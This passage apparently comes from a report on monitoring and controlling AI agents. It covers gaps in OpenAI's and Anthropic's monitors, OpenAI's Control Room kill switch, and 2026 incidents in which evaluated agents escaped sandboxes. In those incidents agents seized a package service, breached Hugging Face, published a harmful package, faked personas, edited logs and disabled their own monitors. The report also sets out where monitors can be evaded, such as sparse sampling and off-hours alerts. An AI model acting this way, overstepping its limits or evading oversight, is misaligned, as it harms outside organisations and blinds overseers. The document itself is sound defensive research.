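Anthropic's monitoring also has gaps. The same article describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using weaker models than the agents they monitor. For part of the traffic, Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part. At that rate, an agent would have to repeat a harmful action about 1,150 times for a 90% chance that at least one instance is sampled, compared with 45 times at OpenAI's 5%. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of its risks and concluded that the risks were low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards.

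An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. When paging is switched on, OpenAI's most urgent security alerts typically reach its staff within 15 minutes. But Diario TI reports that outside the training of the most advanced models, alerts reach people only during working hours, and that OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the 30-hour margin in the replay. A similar escape could therefore succeed over a weekend even if the monitor worked perfectly. Some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically, so in those cases the work would stop without waiting for a person.

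OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some outside use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. If the online shop used such a service, it would have to follow up on alerts itself. It would also be better able than OpenAI to check the leaked key, since it has an account with the payment company and can decide what a monitor may do with the key.

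### Agents that hide their reasoning

The first two layers rely heavily on the model's internal activity and written reasoning. If training penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct, the model might learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning while still misbehaving. OpenAI has seen agents exploit flaws in their reward and write reasoning that hides it.

When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training, so that the model gains nothing by hiding from the monitor. The drawback is that the model may still receive a reward for the flagged behaviour. Monitoring also runs separately from training, so training doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish.

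A network log doesn't depend on what the agent chose to write, so the last layer should hold up better if the agent's reasoning becomes less informative. But a case normally reaches that layer only after the reviewer has flagged it, so an agent with an innocent-looking transcript might never have it compared with the logs. OpenAI could measure this weakness by sending a small random sample of unflagged cases to the last layer, much as it already does with cases that the probes pass. Ordinary network security software could also catch some of the cases the reviewer misses.

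The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful may become less effective as AI develops. If that happens, evidence from outside the transcript would matter more.

### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The figure varied substantially between kinds of work, and it dates from August, so later changes to the system may have altered it.

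Investigating every session would probably cost far more. If the reviewer reads every session, the average cost of monitoring one is

cost of a review + share of sessions flagged × cost of an investigation.

Suppose a review takes 10% as much computing power as the session, and an investigation takes 300% because the investigating agent reads a long history and runs several tests.

| Sessions the reviewer flags (costs assumed) | Average cost, as a share of the agent's own computing |
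|---|---|
| 2% | 10% + 0.02 × 300% = 16% |
| 10% | 10% + 0.10 × 300% = 40% |
| 100% | 10% + 1.00 × 300% = 310% |

When misconduct is rare, most flags are likely to be false alarms, so the reviewer's false alarm rate largely determines whether a company can afford an investigator with tools. It would also determine how often a monitor with live access used that access. If the monitor ran one live check per flagged session, 100,000 sessions would lead to 2,000 live checks at a 2% flag rate and 10,000 at 10%.

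### Control Room

Since November 2026, OpenAI's monitors have also been able to stop an agent through a central system that OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. Control Room keeps track of every research job that uses a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must be linked to an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
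2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. To stop the job, a monitor sends Control Room a termination request with the job's identifier. The engine then refuses all further requests from that job.

The model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the termination request. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

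CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour, compared with 7 in 35 seconds. Most of the potential time saving therefore comes from letting a monitor make the decision. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor watching the training of OpenAI's advanced models can itself order Control Room to stop a job.

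When a monitor should do this without waiting for a person depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a needless stop wastes $10,000 of work, a breach would cost $1 million, and stopping the job would prevent it. The monitor should stop the job if

P(breach) × $1,000,000 > P(no breach) × $10,000,

which is true whenever the chance of a breach is above about 1%. With stakes like these, a monitor can justify a stop on evidence that would be far too weak to accuse an agent of misconduct. But if almost every stop turned out to be needless, researchers would have a strong reason to look for ways around the system. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published neither independent test results for Control Room nor figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

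OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because the code for research jobs changes often and is written by many teams. The engine has fewer, more uniform code paths, so the company can check every request the same way. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring during internal coding work, which shows that monitors need protection from the agents they watch.

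If Control Room fails, whether through a fault or an attack, the engines reject all requests until it recovers. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore lose its own access to the model. OpenAI accepts that an ordinary fault could also halt a lot of harmless research. The rule first applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

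### Why stopping an agent isn't a test

Stopping a job changes a live system, so it belongs at the sixth and riskiest level of access. But this permission only lets the monitor end a job it has identified, which makes it similar to the narrow permissions Hardy proposed. If someone misled the monitor, it could still stop the wrong job, but researchers could usually restart that job and lose only some time.

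Control Room cuts the job off from the model, but the rest of the job may keep running. A program the agent had already started might therefore continue sending requests until someone stopped it separately. Cutting off the model also can't reverse anything the agent has already done.

Codex's auto-review can intervene earlier and refuse an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI lists auto-review among the controls for persistently running agents, alongside sandboxing and a separate identity for each agent. Separate identities can help staff trace an action to the agent that took it. Refusing an action prevents its effects, and stopping a job limits what happens next, but the monitor can't find out whether a claim is true by doing either.

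In the online shop, stopping the coding agent would prevent it from revoking a second key by mistake. But if the agent's report about the leaked key was false, a thief could keep using that key while the agent was stopped and everyone believed the problem was solved. A stop gives people time to run a live check only when the danger comes from the agent's next action. If the danger comes from a false report about finished work, they need to run the check quickly.

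### Investigating faults in a live service

Companies already let agents investigate faults in live services when nobody suspects misconduct. *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* describes agents that deal with slowdowns in OpenAI's products. An alert opens a task, and an agent investigates, records its findings and proposes a fix for an engineer to review. After engineers deploy the fix, another agent checks whether performance has returned to normal.

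To find the cause, the agents search code, read measurements from the running service and follow requests from one part of it to another. They can also profile the software, which means measuring where it uses time or memory. Profiling is a check with a mild side effect, because it can slow the program slightly. OpenAI refined the agents' instructions, which include when to use each tool, by testing the agents on past slowdowns.

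In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600, or about a third. Many of the rest may have been false alarms or problems that went away on their own, so that share isn't a success rate. But a company can run about 17 such investigations a day when engineers have decided in advance which tools the agents may use.

The second agent's check is close to what a monitor of agents would need. The second agent can look at the speed of the live service instead of trusting the first agent's statement that the fix worked. It doesn't need to change anything, because customers' ordinary requests already supply the evidence. However, a service can speed up for other reasons, such as fewer people using it at night, so a return to normal speed is stronger evidence that the slowdown is over than that the fix ended it.

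The shop could sometimes check its key in the same way. If the payment company keeps a list of requests made with each key, the monitor could look for any that arrived after the supposed revocation. An accepted request would show that the key still worked then. A refusal that gave revocation as the reason would be good evidence that the agent had revoked the key. The monitor would not have to use the key itself, but the check would only work if someone else had tried the key after the supposed revocation.

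These methods have an agent investigate problems such as slow servers, and they might work less well on another agent that was deliberately hiding something. An engineer also reviews each proposed fix before it reaches customers. A monitor that must decide within seconds whether to allow an action can't wait for that kind of review, so people would have to agree in advance which live checks it could run.

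## Incidents in which tests or checks reached real systems

CodeRabbit, an AI service that reviews proposed changes to software, does much of what a tool-using monitor does. It reads the new code, runs analysis tools on it and comments on any problems. In January 2025, security researchers used one of those tools to take control of a server the company used to run its business. Of the cases described here, this is the closest to a monitor's check going wrong. The 2026 cases involved agents under test, not monitors, and those agents were trying to break into computers, as they had been asked to. Those cases are still relevant because monitors would rely on the same kinds of boundary.

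### A code reviewer with one tool outside its sandbox

CodeRabbit's engineers ran their analysis tools in sandboxes, except for a Ruby code checker that they had left out by mistake. The checker was meant to read code, but many such checkers can be extended with code from the project they are checking, so checking a stranger's project can mean running part of it.

In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) reports that his test code found the database password, keys for several AI providers, and the private key that identified CodeRabbit to GitHub on the server. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to change their code, so anyone with the private key could change the code in about a million repositories, including private ones.

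The researchers confirmed their access on a few accounts and stopped before they could disrupt the service. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone accessed customer data. The company disabled the tool within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved the tool into its sandbox within twelve. It also added automatic checks that stop engineers from deploying a service outside the sandbox.

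CodeRabbit's language model recognised the danger, and the service posted a comment warning that the researchers' code was a critical security risk while the server was running it. The warning was correct, but the check had already exposed the credentials, so a more accurate monitor would not have prevented this. The monitor might have prevented it by reading the code before running any tools, if it could then refuse to run them.

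Like Hardy's compiler, the tool also ran with authority that its task didn't require, and the extra credentials on the server made the flaw far worse. CodeRabbit needs access to only one customer's code to review a change. GitHub lets a service use its private key to create temporary tokens for a single customer, and Amiet found that these last at most ten minutes. If the server had held only one of those tokens and no other secrets, the same oversight would have exposed one customer for at most ten minutes.

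Amiet (2026), in *How We Exploited Qodo*, reports a similar flaw in Qodo Merge, another AI code reviewer. He obtained a key with administrator rights over Qodo's cloud systems, and an attacker could also have changed customers' code. Two cases from one researcher don't show how common such flaws are, but Amiet wrote in 2025 that other companies he had contacted never replied and that their products were still vulnerable.

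Amiet thinks it is probably impossible to stop every analysis tool from running untrusted code, because a reviewer may use dozens of tools and each one changes over time. He advises companies to assume it will happen, isolate the tools, give them no credentials and block any outgoing connection they don't need.

### OpenAI's package service

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in containers with no direct internet connection. But they installed software through an internal service called Artifactory, which could reach the internet, and OpenAI assumed that agents would use it only to get packages.

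That assumption had been failing for two months, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

- **May.** Agents that should have been working separately began leaving messages for each other on the service. By 26 May, some had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it.
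- **4–7 July.** Heavy use by the agents took the service down. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and resumed the evaluations.
- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet through the service again.
- **11–13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to their tasks.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI then removed the package service from this environment, moved all work there into microVMs and shut down the internal model.

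The first repair fixed one flaw but left the connection in place. Agents reached the internet through the same service within a day after the evaluations resumed.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Difficulty alone may not explain the gap, because agents may also have spent longer on these tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the discussion.

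An operator could also give a monitor a task it has no permitted way to complete, such as confirming from inside a sandbox that the shop's leaked key is inactive. The monitor has less reason to look for a forbidden way if it can answer "unable to determine".

One step in the incident closely resembled a live check. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had permission to make changes. GitHub also tests leaked credentials, to help their owners. The two kinds of request can look much the same to the service that receives them, but they differ in who gave permission and what happens to the result. This agent posted the credentials where other agents could use them. If the shop's monitor finds that the key still works, the record of its check also becomes sensitive.

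METR investigated the incident separately. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, 700 took part in the attack, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to alter their outputs and message logs, but reports that the attempts it observed to alter records of tool use didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors read. The two accounts may concern different copies of the record, in which case it matters which copy a monitor receives.

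### Evaluations with an unintended internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. In the affected tests, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described an offline simulation, but that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet.

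Anthropic first found three incidents. Anthropic later published a fuller assessment that added a fourth, from January 2026.

| Model | Real system reached | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with a name like the fictional target's | The model took credentials and user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Fifteen outside systems ran the model's harmful package, and it used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
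| Internal research model | An unrelated company's application | The model broke in, then stopped when it realised that the company was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | The model broke in after it was unable to abandon its task |

PyPI removed the harmful package within about an hour. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access, then notified the affected organisations. It has since added monitoring and set requirements for outside partners. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

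Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies, which install new software in sandboxes to see whether it is dangerous. These scanners do a job similar to a monitor's. One of them leaked credentials for a live database, so it had the same kind of weakness as CodeRabbit's server. This is a second example of a checker being harmed by the code it was checking, though the 15 systems are too small and unusual a sample to estimate how often scanners fail.

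The companies disagree about how much the models' behaviour mattered. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problem to control of internet access, and finds nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour in the case of the shared company name. In July, Anthropic similarly called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

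Anthropic based that change partly on an experiment with Mythos 5. During the incident, the model clearly described what it was seeing as the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed the same tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but during the task it mostly explained it away or ignored it.

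Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning also led them to conclude that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

The experiment with separate outputs suggests that a monitor would do better to judge the tool outputs before it reads the agent's explanation of them. A monitor could also have looked up the package on PyPI while it was available. This live check would have read only a public page and needed no credentials, and it could have exposed the false belief that the agent's whole argument depended on.

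Models from other companies also got out of Irregular's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that the evaluator's mistake gave its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta didn't name. Meta has not confirmed a further press report that the model altered that company's internal systems.

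Irregular has disabled the affected evaluation and is adding monitoring and more human review. It had checked whether the fictional company's name was in use but missed a little-known website. It now recommends repeating this check before every run, because someone can register a matching address after the test is built, and the unchanged test could then reach a real company.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

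UK AISI had deliberately given its agents live internet access and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse turned off. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. The institute assumed that agents would use the internet to download tools and would attack only the simulated network.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs. In 10 of these, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

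| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in about 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity, so they were not 19 separate decisions to misbehave.

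In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A monitor that checked the project after those edits would have needed an earlier record to detect them. The project's human maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test.

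On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within about an hour. The team detected this through general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and finer control over which sites an agent can reach, and staff will have to justify internet access each time.

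Some of AISI's instructions had also misled agents into thinking they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the misbehavior here either.

### Scans that disturbed industrial equipment

A check can do physical damage even when nobody intends an attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives examples in its guide to securing industrial control systems, the computers that operate machinery, pipelines and power plants. Several involve a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to find which devices are there.

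During one sweep, a nine-foot robotic arm on standby swung 180 degrees. At a computer chip factory, a sweep meant only to take inventory froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Consultants testing a gas company's office network strayed into the connected control network. The control system locked up, and the company couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

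The two sweeps were only requests for information, so they would count as queries on the six levels of access. Engineers had designed much of this older equipment for a few predictable messages, and an unexpected one could make it fail. Whether a query is harmless therefore depends on the device that receives it, and a monitor may know very little about that device. These accidents are old, and newer equipment may handle unexpected messages better, but factories often keep control systems for decades.

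A payment service handles requests from strangers all day, so one request from a monitor about the shop's key is unlikely to disturb it. A valve controller is much more fragile, and the same monitor would need to be far more careful when querying it to check whether an agent had really closed the valve.

### From agents under test to monitors

None of these cases involved an AI monitor damaging a live system, and the frequency of misconduct in these tests is a poor guide to how often a monitor would misbehave. The 2026 agents were told to attack something, ran without their usual safeguards and, in Anthropic's incidents, worked for between 10 and 34 hours. A monitor usually has a narrower task and much less time. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and supporting software in its Codex product could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than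 1% of the original rate.

The faults in the boundaries apply much better to monitors, because most of them existed before any agent did anything wrong, and even an entirely honest monitor would have faced them. Someone had left a network connection open, chosen a company name that was already in use or put a tool on the wrong server.

A monitor that believes it is working on a copy could make this worse, because it would have little reason to be careful with data it thinks is fake. Anthropic's results suggest that contrary evidence may not be enough to correct such a belief. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility far more often but hardly changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that a system was live stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

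Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the limits of the task came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. The experiment started with the model already doing harm, and a monitor that had done nothing wrong might respond better. Even so, a written instruction to query only one system gives weaker protection than a network rule that blocks all the others.

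At AISI, later agents used what an earlier one had left online. At OpenAI, agents in a separate run on 19 July similarly found key material that earlier agents had stored, and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. A monitor that creates a test account or saves a credential during a live check could leave something similar for the agent it is watching.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

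The number of published incidents depends on who searched and how thoroughly. Anthropic's first search missed one set of transcripts, so its fourth incident went undetected for about seven months. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The share of runs with an incident also depends heavily on how many runs are counted.

| Review | Runs with unauthorised actions on real systems | Runs or transcripts searched | Share |
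|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 | 141,006 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider review | 7 | About 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's review | 10 | 122 | About 1 in 12 |

Much of the work in Anthropic's wider search was unrelated to hacking and unlikely to reach a real system, while AISI's runs gave every agent both the opportunity and a motive to reach one. Both figures are correct, but neither applies to a monitor that makes a limited query to a payment service.

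Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Outsiders can't check this figure because, according to The Record, the company did not specify the total number of incidents. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and has no evidence that agents hacked anyone outside them. Calculating an upper limit on the rate from this result would require the number of runs.

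People rarely write about live checks that go well. GitHub, for example, can test a leaked key without incident and have no reason to publish anything. Harmful checks can also go unrecorded, because the damage may look like an ordinary fault or nobody may trace it to the check. The published cases could therefore make live checks look more or less dangerous than they are, and there is no way to tell which from the cases alone. An operator could find out for its own systems only by logging every live check, including the uneventful ones, and asking the systems' owners whether anything had changed.

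## Proposed safeguards for tools that cannot be sandboxed

When a monitor can't settle a claim in a sandbox, its operator can still make a live check safer. The operator can run part of the check on a stand-in, limit what the monitor can reach, arrange to reverse the check's effects, or have something other than the monitor send the request. These safeguards all depend on knowing what a tool does, and tool descriptions aren't always accurate.

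### Sorting tools by their effects

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of the software that surrounds language-model agents, divide an agent's actions into three tiers:

- **Read-only:** browsing code, searching it and reading logs.
- **Sandbox edit:** changing files, running tests and installing temporary software inside an isolated workspace.
- **Full access:** using the network or credentials, deploying or publishing software, deleting files, and rewriting a code repository's history.

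A person has to approve every action in the full-access tier, because its consequences can spread beyond the sandbox.

Asking the payment company whether the shop's leaked key is active changes nothing, but the request needs a network connection and a credential, so it falls into the same tier as publishing software. This classification is cautious, since a monitor with that access could do much more than ask. But if an approval took two minutes, each day's 2,000 live checks in the earlier example would take about 67 hours of staff time. People who approve that many requests tend to stop reading them.

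To approve some live requests automatically, an operator needs to know more about each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's author label it as read-only or as possibly destructive. A tool with no labels counts as possibly destructive by default. Under the standard, all labels are hints, and developers shouldn't rely on them if they come from an untrusted source.

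An honest author can also mislabel a tool, or leave the label unchanged after an update adds a new effect. One label covers the whole tool, even if the tool accepts any database command and so can read a record or delete it.

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, propose analysing the tool's code instead of trusting its description. Their main example is a tool that claims only to write text to a file but also sends usage data to an outside service. Their design, from Brown University, works as follows:

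1. A program analyses the tool's code in advance and lists its effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps each risky operation in a small sandbox, which can check the actual file or web domain when the operation runs. The analysis confirms that the developer hasn't missed any.
3. When a model asks to use the tool, a program on the user's side compares the listed effects with the rules for that request. It either refuses the call or sends limits for the small sandboxes to enforce.

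The analysis alone would be too strict. It can find that a tool writes files but not which file it will write to, so it would have to reject a harmless change to the user's own project.

Adam and colleagues tried the design on three scenarios, each with an intended version and a version with an unwanted effect. In one, the agent published a project to GitHub, and the unwanted version included a file containing a secret key. They replayed the same recorded sessions under four kinds of protection.

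| Protection | Intended versions allowed (of 3) | Unwanted versions blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

Six cases show that the design can work, but they are too few for a good estimate of how often it would fail. The researchers also assumed that something would supply the right rules for each request, which may be the hardest part. Their prototype analyses tools written in Rust, a programming language that makes effects relatively easy to trace, and they expect more false rejections in Python or JavaScript.

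The design is weakest for other companies' web services, where a monitor would most need it, because the analysis can't inspect them and the prototype limits web access only by domain. If listing the shop's keys and charging a customer both use the payment company's domain, a rule that allows one also allows the other. Adam and colleagues suggest that web services could publish similar descriptions of their effects or help enforce the rules, but either would need the companies' cooperation.

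### Doing part of the check elsewhere

A payment company's test mode lets the shop's code call the company's own software without moving money. The results are reliable only if the company applies the same rules in both modes, and a test mode may leave out fraud checks or spending limits. Test mode would help the monitor test the double charge but not check the leaked key, because the key's status exists only in the live records.

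Dry runs check different things in different tools. Amazon's cloud service offers one for commands that manage servers, but it only checks whether the caller has permission. If an agent proposed deleting the wrong server, the dry run would report success as long as the agent had permission to delete it. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, puts a dry-run request through its normal checks and stops before saving the change. Some web services ignore options they don't recognise, so a monitor that adds a dry-run option to a request that doesn't support it might carry out the command for real. People should test each tool's dry run on something unimportant before a monitor relies on it.

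With replayed traffic, engineers record requests from real customers, remove personal details and send the requests to a copy of the software. The shop could replay a busy hour of payments, including cases where customers pressed the button twice, and count the charges that the repaired code tries to make. The copy must be unable to reach the payment company, or the replay will charge those customers again. It can use the company's recorded replies instead, but if the repaired code sends a request that the old code never made, there will be no recorded reply.

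A dedicated test account lets the monitor use the live system without touching a customer's data. The monitor could place an order as a pretend customer, using the shop's own card. This tests the software that customers use, but it has real effects. The warehouse may pack a parcel, and the order will count towards the day's sales unless someone excludes it. An agent that recognises the account could also treat it more carefully than other accounts. The account needs to be short-lived, since UK AISI found that later agents used accounts an earlier one had left online.

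### Narrowing what the monitor can reach

If the monitor has to use the live system, its credential should allow as little as possible. The service has to enforce that limit itself, because a confused monitor may ignore a written instruction. This is easy if the payment company offers a credential that can only list keys. If it offers only an administrator's credential, the shop has to keep that credential away from the monitor.

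The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have published joint guidance on such permissions, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker who takes over a component later can exploit an approval that should have lapsed.

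Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft. A one-year credential stolen at a random point in its life will work for another six months on average, and a ten-minute credential for another five minutes. But an agent that acts every five seconds can send 60 requests in five minutes, so a short life doesn't make a powerful credential safe.

An allowlist names the services a monitor may contact and blocks everything else. For the payment company, it should name the exact request as well as the domain. It also has to account for where each service can connect. For example, OpenAI's agents could reach only a package service, but that service could reach the internet.

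Rate limits matter most when a faulty rule makes many checks go wrong together. If staff take 30 minutes to notice the fault, a monitor limited to one request every three minutes will have made about 10 harmful checks by then. A limit of 20 an hour allows the same average rate, but all 20 requests could go out in the first minute. Neither limit helps if a single request can cause a disaster.

### Arranging to undo the effects

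Database researchers worked out a way to reverse long operations in the 1980s. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem considered operations that take so long that locking every record until they finish would hold up other users. They split such an operation into steps T₁ to Tₙ and gave each step except the last a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The system then guarantees one of two sequences. Either every step finishes,

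T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or the operation fails after step *j* and the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order,

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

For example, a test purchase might create an order, reserve an item, charge the shop's own card and confirm the order. If the confirmation fails, the system refunds the card, releases the item and cancels the order. A monitor would also reverse a successful purchase, so it would need a compensating action for the confirmation too.

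Compensating actions can't undo every effect of a test. While the test holds the last item in stock, a real customer may see that it has sold out and leave. The compensating actions can also fail. If each of the four worked 99% of the time and they failed independently, about one test in 25 would leave at least one change in place (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%). If the monitor retried a refund with a new reference number, it could issue the refund twice, just as a restored agent in *ACRFence* sent the same payment twice.

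*GoEX*, a 2024 design by Patil and colleagues, applied similar ideas to language models. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action once they can see its result. Their system therefore lets a model act, gives the user a way to undo the action, and limits the possible damage where undoing it isn't practical. Undoing suits changes to files or database records better than chat messages, because deleting a message doesn't help if somebody has already read it.

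*STRATUS* (2025) is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. It undoes a set of changes if they leave the service worse than before, so the agents can try a repair without making the fault permanent. On two sets of benchmark problems, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. This is encouraging for a monitor that has to test a repair inside its own company's systems. But the repairs were made in test environments, and the safeguard works only if the system can reverse every change it makes, while the shop can't reverse what happens inside the payment company.

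For these reasons, a compensating action works better as a backup than as a reason to allow a risky check. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends that automated incident responses be narrow in scope and approved in advance, as well as reversible.

### Proposing a test without running it

A monitor can suggest a live check without having the power to carry it out. In one sense every agent already works this way because, as Adam and colleagues point out, a language model only writes a request, and an ordinary program carries it out. This separation gives little protection if the program accepts any request, so the program has to limit the model to a few choices.

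For checks on keys, the shop could set it up like this:

1. People write a short menu of permitted checks, such as "look up the status of key number *n*".
2. After reading the transcript, the monitor chooses a check and gives the key's number in the shop's own records. It never sees the key itself or the credential for the payment account.
3. A fixed program confirms that the number belongs to a key under investigation and that the monitor hasn't exceeded its rate limit.
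4. The program sends the request and reduces the reply to "active", "revoked", "not found" or "unable to determine".
5. It records the request and the full reply in a log that neither the agent nor the monitor can change.

Reducing the reply to one of four possible answers keeps any hostile text in it from reaching the monitor. It also removes the need to revoke the monitor's tools after it reads an untrusted transcript, because even a monitor under an attacker's influence can only choose from the menu.

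The monitor could still leak information through its choice of request. With 3 checks and 200 keys, it can make 600 different requests, so someone who could see which one it chose would learn up to about 9 bits (log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2), roughly one written character. By contrast, a monitor with open network access could send an entire password in a single request. Many restricted requests could still add up to a long message, which is another reason to limit how often the monitor can make them.

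An attacker could also persuade the monitor not to ask for a check. The shop can avoid this by having the program run the most important checks automatically. For example, whenever someone closes a ticket about a leaked key, the program could look up the key's status without needing an AI monitor.

A person can run, or at least approve, unusual checks that aren't on the menu. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderately risky actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. Using several agents adds less protection if they make the same mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but at least 5% if half of each reviewer's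 misses came from a shared blind spot.

The person also needs to see the exact request and where its details came from. A monitor's summary isn't enough, because a transcript that misled the monitor may also have shaped its summary.

### An early monitor for the open internet

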